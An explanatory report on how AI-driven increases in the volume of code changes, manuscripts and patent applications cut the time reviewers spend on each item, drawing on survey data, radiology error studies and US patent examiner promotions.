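# How AI-driven increases in decision volume reduce the scrutiny each decision receives

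## What reviewers do and what changes when volume rises

In review, a person checks a piece of work and decides whether it may take effect. Editors review manuscripts, patent examiners review applications, and software engineers review each other's changes to a program. The number of reviewers usually grows slowly, but artificial intelligence can make the number of items grow quickly because text, code and applications now take very little effort to produce. If items increase faster than reviewers, each item gets less of a reviewer's time.

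Many laws rely on human review. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems have human overseers who can detect and address anomalies, and Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that such rules assume that reviewers have enough capacity to scrutinise what they approve. Scrutiny is the time and effort a reviewer spends looking for faults in one item. Approval by itself is a formal act that takes a second, so an organisation can approve many items with very little scrutiny. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers may mistake a person's presence in the workflow for that person's judgement.

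### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 items, and 100 are faulty. The reviewer accepts or rejects each one without knowing whether it is faulty. The figures below are invented, but the same four cells apply to any review step.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 80 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Sound items | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (correct acceptances) | 900 |
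| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of items that are faulty before anyone looks at them, here 10%. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer catches: 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects: 45 out of 900, or 5%. The rejection rate covers everything the reviewer turned down, rightly or wrongly, and comes to 12.5%. It follows from the other three:

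rejection rate = prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Most organisations know their rejection rate because they only have to count rejections. Few know their hit rate, because measuring it requires knowing which accepted items were faulty. The rejection rate is a poor substitute because it can fall for different reasons. Suppose it falls from 12.5% to 6.5%. The work may have improved. If 20 items in a thousand are now faulty and the reviewer performs as before, there are 16 hits and 49 false alarms, and 4 faulty items get through. Or the work may be no better, with 100 faulty items in a thousand, and the reviewer now catches 40 of them while raising 25 false alarms. That also makes 65 rejections, but 60 faulty items get through.

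The decision criterion is how much evidence of a fault a reviewer needs before flagging an item. A reviewer with 80 hits and 45 false alarms who starts flagging on weaker suspicion, without getting better at spotting faults, might end up with 90 hits and about 100 false alarms. If the same reviewer started to require near-certainty, the figures might drop to 60 hits and a dozen false alarms. So a falling hit rate can mean that the reviewer has become worse at spotting faults, or that the reviewer spots them as well as before but requires more evidence. Reviewers tend to require more evidence when faults become rare.

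### Minutes per item

The arithmetic behind the whole subject is one division:

minutes per item = reviewer minutes ÷ number of items

A reviewer with 24 items and a working day of 480 minutes has 20 minutes for each. With 240 items, the same reviewer has 2 minutes for each. These are averages, and a sensible reviewer will spend more time on some items than others, but the total is still 480 minutes. Scrutiny falls slightly more than the averages suggest, because part of the time goes on fixed chores. If opening the file and recording the decision take one minute per item, the time left for examining it falls from 19 minutes to 1.

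Naito writes the same constraint as an inequality. Let V be the number of items in a period, L the reviewer time needed to check one item properly, and C the reviewer time available. The reviewer can properly check every item only if V × L ≤ C. In the example, 240 items at 20 minutes each require 4,800 minutes, and the reviewer has 480. Once the load exceeds capacity, either some items get no review or each gets a shallower one, and either way the chance d of catching a given fault falls. If p is the prevalence of faults, the number missed is V × p × (1 − d). Naito presents the inequality as a hypothesis about institutions and has not calibrated it against data, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

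It also makes the growth in missed faults hard for managers to see. With 24 items a day, a prevalence of 10% and a hit rate of 80%, the reviewer catches about 1.9 faults a day and misses about 0.5. If volume rises to 240 items and the hit rate falls to 50%, which is a guess for illustration, the reviewer catches 12 and misses 12. Misses have risen 25 times. But the organisation mostly sees the catches, as Naito notes, and those have risen about sixfold, so the review step looks busier and more useful than before. Radiology has some of the better measurements of how the hit rate depends on time.

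### What an organisation can do with 240 items

The organisation in the example can hire, but to keep spending 20 minutes on each item it needs ten reviewers where it had one. Naito argues that hiring only postpones the problem wherever the load grows at a compound rate and capacity does not. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise flat capacity delays the problem by 2.6 years. But if staff can grow by the same percentage as the load, the load never overtakes them, and a firm that earns money on every extra item could in principle hire at that rate. Some firms plan to cut staff instead. Tate and Yang report in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that a senior manager at a multinational told them the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months and needed to work out how AI tools could make that possible.

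It can let a queue grow. If the reviewer keeps to 24 items a day, the other 216 wait, and after a five-day week the backlog is 1,080 items, or 45 working days of review. Software firms show signs of this. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which wait for approval before being merged into the main program. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells analytics on software teams. The median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5% between each organisation's period of lowest AI use and its period of highest. That time presumably includes waiting as well as reading, so the increase is not evidence of more careful review.

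It can check a sample, giving 24 of the 240 items a proper 20 minutes each and passing the rest without review. If the sample is random and the reviewer catches 80% of the faults in it, the review catches 8% of all faults, because nine in ten are in items no one reviews. A two-minute look at every item would catch more if it found over 8% of the faults. However, the random sample provides a decent estimate of how much of the incoming work is faulty, which the two-minute looks do not. In the same Faros data, pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%, though Treude and Baltes caution that some developers now review code inside their conversations with an AI agent, which leaves no trace on the pull request.

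Sampling works better when the organisation can tell which items are risky and send reviewers there first, a practice known as triage. Fourteen of the 50 industry documents that Treude and Baltes reviewed describe some version of it. But triage needs a signal of risk, and AI has made one such signal, the author's track record, less reliable. An engineer told Newman, Bird and colleagues (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026) that reviewers used to go easier on colleagues whose code usually worked. The engineer said that every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's would get, because reviewers can't tell how closely the author has read it.

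When volume rises and nobody decides how to handle it, reviewers tend to check each item faster. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% found it easier. Asked how often they had reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. These are self-reports from one company, with a response rate of 9%, and nobody measured how many faults the reviewers missed. In interviews, some engineers also described pressure from the people whose code they were reviewing. One said, "They want an approval, they don't want a review."

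Real organisations also have some slack that the 480-minute example leaves out. The median developer in the survey spent six to ten hours a week on review, which leaves other work to take time from, and 28% said that review cut into their other duties at least half the time. Organisations can also refuse items. Restricting who may submit was the most commonly adopted of the responses that Treude and Baltes catalogued. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from contributors whom no maintainer has vouched for. Refusing items protects the time available for each remaining one, but it also turns away good work unread.

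Lastly, the organisation can hand part of the checking to a machine.

### AI that produces items and AI that helps to judge them

AI enters the arithmetic in two places, and discussions of AI and review often run them together.

When AI is used to produce work, it adds to the number of items that need review. Tate and Yang describe "content creators" who can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, often outside their own field, which an expert then spends hours correcting. They say the writer of a draft used to put in about 80% of the total effort and the reviewer 20%, and that these proportions have now more than reversed. Generating drafts faster doesn't give reviewers more time. If their time is fixed, more items mean less time for each, however good the generating tool is.

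Better tools can produce better items, which need less checking, but only up to a point. If the number of items grows tenfold, the number of faulty ones stays the same only if the fault rate falls to a tenth of what it was, say from 10% to 1%. The reviewer then has to find the same number of faulty items among ten times as many, with no more time. The items may also become harder to check. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 60% of respondents said they met overlarge changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 13% said they met them less often. For authors who could not explain their own changes, the figures were 49% and 26%. However, written descriptions that lacked the needed context had become less common, and there was no clear change in how often code arrived without adequate testing.

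AI that assists reviewers reduces the human time each item needs. Suppose half of a 20-minute review goes on routine matters, such as style and known types of error, and a tool takes these over reliably. The reviewer can then spend all 20 minutes on design and intent, or review 48 items a day and still give those harder questions the 10 minutes they got before. This is why AI assistance, unlike AI production, can preserve scrutiny. But a tool that does half the work only makes room for volume to double. To make room for a tenfold rise, it would have to do nine-tenths of the work, and catching faults in that portion would depend entirely on the tool's hit rate, because no person would check it. The gain also disappears if management fills all the saved time with more items.

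The same survey provides what little evidence there is on the net effect. In it, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviewing, 4% said it had made the quality worse, and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet none of the four measures of AI use and exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than people who had not. Newman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, and the interviews support this. Either way, 82% of the sample had used AI assistance, and it had not visibly offset the extra volume.

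### How far AI has raised volume

In the most careful count, *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found that the management journal *Organization Science* received 42% more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. They ran the abstracts through a detector of AI-written text and found that submissions with little or no AI writing had declined since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, while those with more of it accounted for nearly all the growth. If the hours available for review stay the same, a 42% rise reduces 20 minutes per item to 14. The editors still screened submissions, and they rejected 69.6% of the most heavily AI-written manuscripts without sending them to referees, against 43.7% of those with the least AI writing. This spared the referees but left more work for the volunteers who do the first screening.

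Figures from elsewhere in research are similar or somewhat larger. Gartenberg and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, rose 75% between 2023 and 2025. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. He also reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the number in November. The trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting, but one month is weak evidence of a trend.

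The volume of code has grown faster. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) includes an earlier Faros AI dataset covering more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 154% larger. Together, these increases gave reviewers about five times as much changed code, so counting only pull requests can badly understate the load. Review time rose by 91%. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges at the software company rose from about 30 to about 74 on the busiest weekdays. Incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, as one would expect if each change stayed about as risky as before.

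Merged pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, quadrupled in a year, Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 (*GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*). According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), AI agents started 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, and their share of the total rose from 17% to over 40%. These totals don't measure how many people reviewed the pull requests, or whether anyone did.

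Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Rojas (2026), in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*, attributes the increase to work handed over to Claude, not to a larger engineering team. If a person had spent 20 minutes on each change in May, the same staff hours would have allowed less than two minutes per change in September. The published figures cover merges and computing infrastructure, but not how many changes a person read or how many faults got through review.

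Researchers have seldom studied tenfold rises in volume directly, so much of the evidence on scrutiny comes from smaller changes, such as a doubling of pace, a few hours less per case, or a somewhat longer list. Extending those results to a tenfold rise involves some guesswork. A reviewer whose time per item falls from 20 minutes to 14 may skip a second look, while one whose time falls to 2 minutes may not get through the item even once.

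## How less time per case affects the errors radiologists miss

How much a reviewer loses when the time per item falls depends on how quickly looking turns up faults. A simple formula gives one possible answer:

D(t) = Dmax × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here D(t) is the hit rate when the reviewer spends t minutes on each item. Dmax is the hit rate the same reviewer would reach with unlimited time, which is below 100% because even a patient expert misses some faults. τ (tau) measures how long the item takes to examine. After τ minutes the reviewer has found about 63% of the faults they would ever find, and after 2τ minutes about 86%. The curve takes this shape if a findable fault not yet found is equally likely to turn up in each further minute.

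The formula is illustrative, and the numbers in the table are invented. They are based on the 480-minute day from the earlier example, a τ of 10 minutes, a Dmax of 95% and a prevalence of 5%.

| Items per day | Minutes per item | Hit rate | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 82% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 48 | 10 | 60% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 120 | 4 | 31% | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 240 | 2 | 17% | 2.1 | 9.9 |
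| 480 | 1 | 9% | 2.2 | 21.8 |

A modest cut in the time per item lowers the hit rate modestly. A 42% rise in volume would leave roughly 14 minutes per item, and with that much time the hit rate is 72% instead of 82%. With 2 minutes per item, it is 17%.

As more items arrive, the number of faults caught levels off at about 2.3 a day. The reviewer has only 480 minutes a day. The first minute on an item is the most productive, but even then the reviewer finds a fault in only about one faulty item in eleven. Misses keep rising, because nearly every extra faulty item gets through once catches level off. A tenfold rise in volume therefore doubles the catches and multiplies the misses by 46.

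A quick look at all 240 items still catches twice as many faults as spending 20 minutes on each of a random 24. However, this advantage almost disappears if opening and recording each item takes a minute. The number of faults caught then peaks at about 1.5 a day, when the reviewer receives around 90 items, and falls to 1.1 at 240.

The hit rate depends only on the ratio of t to τ. If an AI tool cuts τ, the time an item takes to examine, from 10 minutes to 1, a reviewer with 2 minutes per item again has a hit rate of 82%. The reviewer catches 9.9 faults a day and misses 2.1, which is ten times as many misses as with 24 items but the same share of the faulty items. If the tool only halves τ, the hit rate is 31%. Items that are harder to follow have a higher τ.

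Radiology offers some tests of how closely real reviewers follow such a curve, because hospitals log when radiologists finish each report and colleagues reread some of the scans. Radiologists' on-call work at one hospital also quadrupled between 2006 and 2020, according to *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*. The Royal College of Radiologists' *2025 clinical radiology workforce census report* puts Britain's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%. The radiologists in the studies below mostly worked without AI.

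### Reading faster

The most direct test is a small experiment published in 2015. Five senior radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty twice as fast. They made 6 major misses in 60 cases at normal speed (10%) and 16 in 60 at the faster speed (26.6%). Four of the five did worse when they hurried.

In the table, halving the time from 20 minutes to 10 raises the share of faults missed from 18% to 40%, a factor of 2.2, compared with 2.7 in the experiment. This agreement is weak evidence, because the experiment had so few misses that its true factor could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1.1 and 6. The radiologists had also estimated their own normal speeds, and they hurried because the experimenters told them to, which may differ from hurrying because a worklist is long.

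Some images need very little time. In laboratory tests with chest X-rays, readers missed more cancers when they had one second than when they had four, but in some of the experiments four seconds worked about as well as unlimited time. Readers noticed obvious cancers almost every time in a quarter of a second, but sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked. A single τ is therefore a simplification, because a real caseload includes abnormalities that anyone sees at once, some that almost nobody sees, and others in between, for which losing time matters most.

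CT colonography is a slow task in which a radiologist searches many images of the bowel for polyps and cancers. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019) examined 5,191 scans read by seven radiologists at two English hospitals. Radiologists who spent longer on the scans they called normal found more polyps than their faster colleagues. The association was weak, and a comparison of seven people can't separate the effect of speed from that of skill.

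The same radiologists found fewer polyps as the day went on. They flagged 21.7% of the scans they read first in a day, and follow-up tests confirmed a polyp or cancer in 12.3%. From the fifth scan onwards, they flagged 13.7%, with 7.6% confirmed. Both hospitals' radiologists normally read scans in date order, so there is no obvious reason why later patients would have been healthier, though the radiologists may sometimes have read urgent cases first.

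Less time per scan can explain only part of this. At one hospital, the average reading time fell from 19.9 minutes for the first scan to 16.4 minutes from the fifth onwards. At the other, reading time stayed constant, but detection still fell. Obaro and colleagues suspect fatigue. A tired reader gets less out of each minute, which corresponds to a longer τ in the formula, so a heavy workload can lower the hit rate even when reading time doesn't fall.

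Breast screening provides the best evidence on the other side. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. The 360 specialists who read them worked at their own pace and took breaks when they chose. They spent an average of 73.7 seconds on each woman's images at the start of a session, but 55.1 seconds, a quarter less, by the 200th woman without a break.

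Over the same stretch, the share of women the specialists recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant change in the share of cancers caught. The women whose cases were read late in a session were probably no different from those whose cases were read early, because in half of the trial two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went.

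That result doesn't rule out a loss. The estimated change in the odds of detecting a cancer was tiny for every five extra women, but compounded over 200 women, it could be anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3%, given the statistical uncertainty. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, found that over the first 100 cases of a session, cancers caught fell by about 5% and false alarms by about 19%.

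Even so, these specialists cut their time by a quarter with little loss of accuracy, while the five radiologists in the experiment cut theirs by half and lost much more. The formula is consistent with both results, because someone who already spends several times τ on each case is on the flat part of the curve and can speed up with almost no loss. The specialists could also choose which cases to hurry, whereas a radiologist who has to double the pace to clear a worklist has less choice about which looks to skip.

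### Busy shifts and recorded errors

Most research on workload compares busy days with quiet ones. Murphy's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts* describes an analysis in which neuroradiologists, who read scans of the brain and spine, had interpreted an average of 46.6 examinations in shifts with a recorded error and 34.1 in shifts without one. Allegretto's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* reports on a University of Groningen study of 49 errors on CT scans. The radiologist's workload on the days of those errors averaged 121% of their own norm, although 15 of the errors occurred on days that were lighter than normal.

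Both comparisons overstate the effect of being busy. Radiologists have more chances to make an error on a shift with 47 examinations than on one with 34, so busy shifts would have more errors even if every examination carried the same risk. Errors per examination is the better measure.

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, measured how the error rate at one American academic hospital changed with the number of examinations in a shift. They found 643 errors by 16 neuroradiologists between 2014 and 2020, a rate of 2.36 per 1,000 examinations. They divided the shifts in several ways, two of which are below.

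| Three groups: examinations per shift | Errors per 1,000 | Four groups: examinations per shift | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 | 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| 20–28 | 1.88 | 25–66 | 2.44 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 | 67–90 | 3.03 |
| | | 91 or more | 2.07 |

In their main comparison, Ivanovic and colleagues take the highest rate, 3.03, from the four-group division and the lowest, 1.34, from the three-group division. The highest rate is 2.26 times the lowest, or 126% higher, not "226% higher" as they report. Within the four-group division, the ratio is 1.91. Even that ratio may be too high, because they searched for the cutoffs that separated the data most sharply, which tends to exaggerate differences.

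The error rate dips on the busiest shifts, those with 91 or more examinations, but there were few such shifts, and the difference between them and the quietest group was not statistically significant. Ivanovic and colleagues attribute the dip to the small sample and see no reason to think that those shifts are safer. The dip could also occur because very long lists contain mostly simple scans, or because only the fastest and most confident radiologists read that many.

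The analysis did not adjust for other differences between busy and quiet shifts. Shifts ran from 6 to 12 hours, so a high count may reflect a long shift as much as a fast pace. Errors also depend on how long a radiologist has been working. Research reviewed in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* found that radiologists' errors came on average about nine hours into a shift. Case difficulty could bias the result in the opposite direction. If busy shifts contain more simple scans, as Ivanovic and colleagues think plausible, rushing a given scan is riskier than the table shows.

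The recorded errors are also a small fraction of the real ones. They came from corrected reports and from a check in which each neuroradiologist on duty reviewed three randomly chosen examinations. Earlier studies reported major errors in 2% to 6% of radiology examinations, at least eight times the rate here. The comparison between busy and quiet shifts is still valid if the same share of errors was recorded on both, but nobody has tested this.

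If every shift had lasted nine hours, a neuroradiologist with 19 examinations would have had 28 minutes for each, and one with 80 would have had just under 7. With the invented numbers used earlier, a drop of that size multiplies the share of faults missed by about five, but the recorded error rate only doubled. Real neuroradiologists may need less time than the illustration assumes, and those on quiet shifts presumably spent some of the 28 minutes on other work. The higher rate also applies to four times as many examinations, so at these rates a shift of 80 produces nine or ten times as many recorded errors as a shift of 19.

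There is little more recent evidence on pace. In 2025, *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* compared emergency reports from day and night shifts at a hospital where juniors wrote 26.1 reports an hour by day and 20.2 by night. Seniors corrected slightly fewer of the night reports. This is consistent with a slower pace reducing errors, but the difference was not significant, and the hospital also required long rests around night shifts.

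### Why slower readings can contain more errors

Some of the evidence seems to contradict the formula. A 2023 study by Ivanovic and colleagues compared 564 examinations that contained an error with 1,019 that did not, all from the same hospital database. The examinations with errors had taken longer to read, an average of 16.3 minutes compared with 14.8, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*.

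The examinations with errors also came from busier shifts, averaging 50 examinations against 45.4 for those without errors. Comparing individual examinations is fairer than comparing shifts with and without errors, because a busier shift has more chances to include an error. The gap is correspondingly smaller, at 10% rather than 37%. Medical Xpress' *Diagnostic errors in neuroradiology* (2023) explains that the researchers matched each examination containing an error with error-free ones of the same type by the same radiologist, so the results don't simply reflect differences in how careful radiologists are. Longer reading times and higher shift volumes were each associated with more errors after the researchers adjusted for the other.

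Hard cases can produce the link between long readings and errors even if extra time always helps. Suppose easy scans have a τ of 5 minutes and hard ones a τ of 20, and a radiologist spends 10 minutes on each easy scan and 20 on each hard one. With a Dmax of 95% for both, the radiologist misses 18% of the faults in easy scans and 40% of those in hard scans. Someone who looked only at reading times would conclude that slow reading causes errors. But spending 40 minutes on each hard scan would have reduced the share missed to 18%.

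Matching by type of examination doesn't remove this problem, because two brain scans of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Ivanovic and colleagues suggested complexity and interruptions as explanations. Interruptions would affect the data because the study measured reading time as the minutes since the radiologist finished the previous report. A phone call during a reading lengthens that interval without adding scrutiny, and may make the radiologist lose concentration. The link between reading time and errors appeared on weekdays but not at weekends, and neither explanation obviously accounts for this.

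In another comparison of neuroradiologists' errors, those who failed to see an abnormality were reading about 6.0 cases an hour, while those who saw it but misinterpreted it were reading 5.0. This is roughly what we would expect if rushing mainly shortens the search for abnormalities. A radiologist who has found something odd and can't decide what it means may spend a long time on the case and still be wrong.

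### Limits on reading volume

If hurried reading causes misses, limiting how many examinations a radiologist reads per hour could reduce them. Ivanovic and colleagues report that the Royal College of Radiologists recommended in 2012 that a radiologist read at most six CT or MRI examinations an hour, or two if they were complex. In 2022 the Japanese College of Radiology recommended at most four an hour. The American College of Radiology has issued no such guideline.

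Ivanovic and colleagues propose a limit of 19 to 26 examinations per shift, or two to three an hour over nine hours. Japan's national guideline would allow 36 examinations in the same nine hours, and Britain's would allow 54. At the American hospital, shifts of that size had about one and a half times the error rate of shifts with 24 or fewer examinations.

The RCR has since replaced the British limit with *Radiology reporting figures for service planning 2022*, which gives averages to help departments estimate how many staff they need. The average for a four-hour session is 16 reports on CT scans of a single body region, or 80 on plain X-rays. The RCR says departments should not treat these figures as a minimum or a maximum, or use them to judge individuals. It also says reading speed is poorly related to accuracy, and cites research in which radiologists made more errors in sessions of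 fewer than 24 reports.

In the records behind the new figures, radiologists in seven hospital groups took an average of 15 minutes to report a CT scan of one body region during normal hours, but 7 minutes when they worked extra hours for a fee per scan. The per-scan work excluded emergencies, so the two sets of scans differed, and the records contain no error rates. They do show that a radiologist's pace depends partly on how the hospital pays for the work.

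Obaro and colleagues suggest that radiologists spend at least 20 minutes on a CT colonography scan before calling it normal, and read no more than four scans without a break. Doctors who examine the bowel directly with a camera already have a similar minimum time. Those who withdrew the camera in under six minutes found less than half as many growths as colleagues who took longer.

Opponents of mandatory limits, who include radiologists and vision scientists, accept that haste must cause errors at some point but say nobody knows where that point is. It probably differs between people and types of scan. Experts are faster and more accurate than trainees, so a rule that slows everyone to the same pace would hold back some of the best readers. Slowing down may also do little to reduce errors. When experimenters made people search longer for rare targets, the error rate did not change, and in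 an older study, most of the findings that trainee radiologists added late in a reading were false.

Lawsuits give these opponents a practical reason to worry. In a 2020 case over a missed bleed around the brain, lawyers used keystroke records to show that the radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on a CT scan of the head and neck, or about half a second per image. A typical American workload allows only 0.9 seconds per image, assuming the equivalent of about 34 abdominal CT scans a day, 679 images per scan and some time for interruptions. Time per image is also a poor measure of scrutiny, because many of those images are repeat views or thinner slices of the same tissue.

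These are good arguments against a single national limit, but weaker ones against a department setting its own limit at the point where its measured error rates start to climb. Ivanovic and colleagues recommend something close to this when they say that each institution should analyse its own data.

Limiting how many scans radiologists read also doesn't reduce the number that need reading. HealthDay's *2014 to 2023 saw increase in imaging turnaround time* (2026) reports that the time American outpatients' scans waited for interpretation rose by 113% over those years, so part of the growing load already goes into a queue. Obaro and colleagues consider an unread scan more dangerous than one read imperfectly. The invented figures at the start of this section are consistent with this view, since with 240 items arriving, a limit of 24 cuts the reviewer's catches from 2.1 faults a day to 1.0.

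## Why hurried reviewers approve more, with evidence from patent examination

The curve in the previous section models review as a search that stops when time runs out. Most reviewers also have to act on what they find, and approving an item usually takes less work than refusing it. A software engineer can approve a change with one click but has to explain a refusal and then read the revised version.

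Refusing an application takes more work than approving it, and in American patent examination the difference is unusually large. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) must presume that an application deserves a patent. To refuse it, an examiner has to find a legal ground and set it out in writing. If the examiner can't do that in the time available, the applicant gets the patent, which gives its owner exclusive rights to the invention until 20 years after filing.

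Some grounds for rejection take longer to establish than others. An examiner can reject an invention as not new by finding one earlier publication that covers all of it. Rejecting it as obvious usually requires finding several publications that each cover a part, and then explaining why a skilled person would have combined them.

The earlier formula for the hit rate can include this extra work. Let T be the hours available for an application, r the hours needed to read it and w the hours needed to write a refusal. The search has to succeed while there are still w hours left, so the time for searching is T − r − w:

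hit rate = Dmax × (1 − e^(−(T − r − w)/τ))

The figures below are invented. They assume a Dmax of 95%, a τ of 5 hours and 3 hours of reading.

| Hours per application | Hit rate if a refusal takes no time to write | Hit rate if it takes 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 86% |
| 15 | 86% | 72% |
| 10 | 72% | 31% |

Halving the time lowers the hit rate by 20 percentage points if refusals take no time to write, and by 55 points if they take five hours.

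A hurried examiner may also raise the decision criterion, requiring stronger grounds to refuse an application, because writing up a doubtful ground takes time needed for the next application. This reduces wrongful refusals (false alarms) as well as correct ones (hits), so some of the extra approvals are correct.

Reviewers who are short of time generally shift towards whichever decision takes less work, which for patent examiners is approval. Where refusing is quicker, as when an editor turns down a manuscript without consulting referees or an insurer denies claims by default, haste should increase refusals instead.

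### Promotions that cut examiners' time

The best evidence comes from how the USPTO sets examiners' workloads. Each time it promotes an examiner, it cuts the hours allowed per application by roughly 10–15%, presumably because experienced people work faster. An examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half as much time for the same application as one at GS-7.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to measure how review time affects decisions. Their 2014 working paper, which contains the full analysis, covers about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012.

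Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, because comparing senior examiners with junior ones would be misleading if those who stay and win promotion had been more lenient all along. Frakes and Wasserman also adjusted for the calendar year, since grant rates can drift across the whole office. Supervisors assign applications within a technical field more or less at random, so promoted examiners shouldn't start to receive better ones.

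The effect of experience is harder to separate from that of time per application, because examiners gain years of service as they move up the grades. But they wait different lengths of time for promotion, especially in the higher grades, so some have less time per application than others with the same length of service. The last column below uses this variation to remove the effect of experience, measured in two-year bands. The two columns of hours cover one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex.

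| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with GS-7 (points) | Same, adjusted for experience (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
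| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 10.2 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

Examiners granted 68% of applications. Their grant rate was 19.0 percentage points higher at GS-14 than it had been at GS-7, or 10.8 points higher after adjusting for experience. The 10.8-point estimate is safer because grant rates rise by nearly 8 points after an examiner's first two years, regardless of grade. Summaries often express the increase between grades as a percentage of the average grant rate, as in the "13 to 29 percent" that Wasserman (2019) gave a Senate committee in *Promoting the Useful Arts*.

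Grant rates between promotions also suggest that time is the cause. Examiners who stayed in one grade long enough began to grant fewer patents. At GS-14, the grant rate jumped on promotion but was about 7 percentage points lower by the ninth year in the grade. Long experience seems to make examiners stricter, perhaps because they get better at building a case for refusal. Examiners also received pay rises within a grade without a matching jump in grants, so higher pay probably doesn't explain the jumps at promotion.

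Looser supervision is a more serious rival explanation. The last two promotions in the table also allow examiners to sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval, and they account for 5.8 points of the 10.8-point rise in grant rates. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, but supervisors may informally check trusted examiners less. Frakes and Wasserman reply that the pattern of declining rejections fits a shortage of time better than slacking. Obviousness rejections, which take the most work, fell most consistently. Rejections of inventions as useless or as a kind that cannot be patented, which need no search of earlier publications, did not fall.

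Examiners also appear to have searched less at higher grades. On average, the examiner found 54.5% of the earlier publications cited in a granted patent, and the applicant supplied the rest. The examiner's share was 4 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. This share is a crude measure of effort, and it covers only applications that were granted.

### Whether the extra patents were bad ones

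A higher grant rate could mean fewer wrongful refusals, so Frakes and Wasserman also looked at what happened to the patents. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force, and they tend to let worthless ones lapse. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were about 21 percentage points less likely to survive the first renewal, at four years, than those they granted at GS-7. At eight years the gap was 42 points.

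The extra patents alone cannot explain the eight-year gap. The study's estimates imply grant rates of about 54% at GS-7 and 73% at GS-14, so roughly a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14 are extra. Even if owners had abandoned all of them, the renewal rate would have fallen by only about a quarter. Renewals are also only indirect evidence of examiners' mistakes, because a valid patent can be commercially worthless.

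Drug patents provide a better test because companies usually seek the same patent in Europe, where the legal standards are similar and examiners have a reputation for thoroughness. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) used European decisions to check American ones on "secondary" patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage or how patients take it. After a promotion, American examiners granted more of these patents, and the share of their granted patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points.

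That is a surprisingly large effect for a 10–15% cut in time. Across all technologies, the share of American patents also allowed in Europe and Japan was only 7 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, according to slides for Frakes and Wasserman's *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*. Secondary drug patents may be unusually hard to judge, or the 10-point estimate may be too high.

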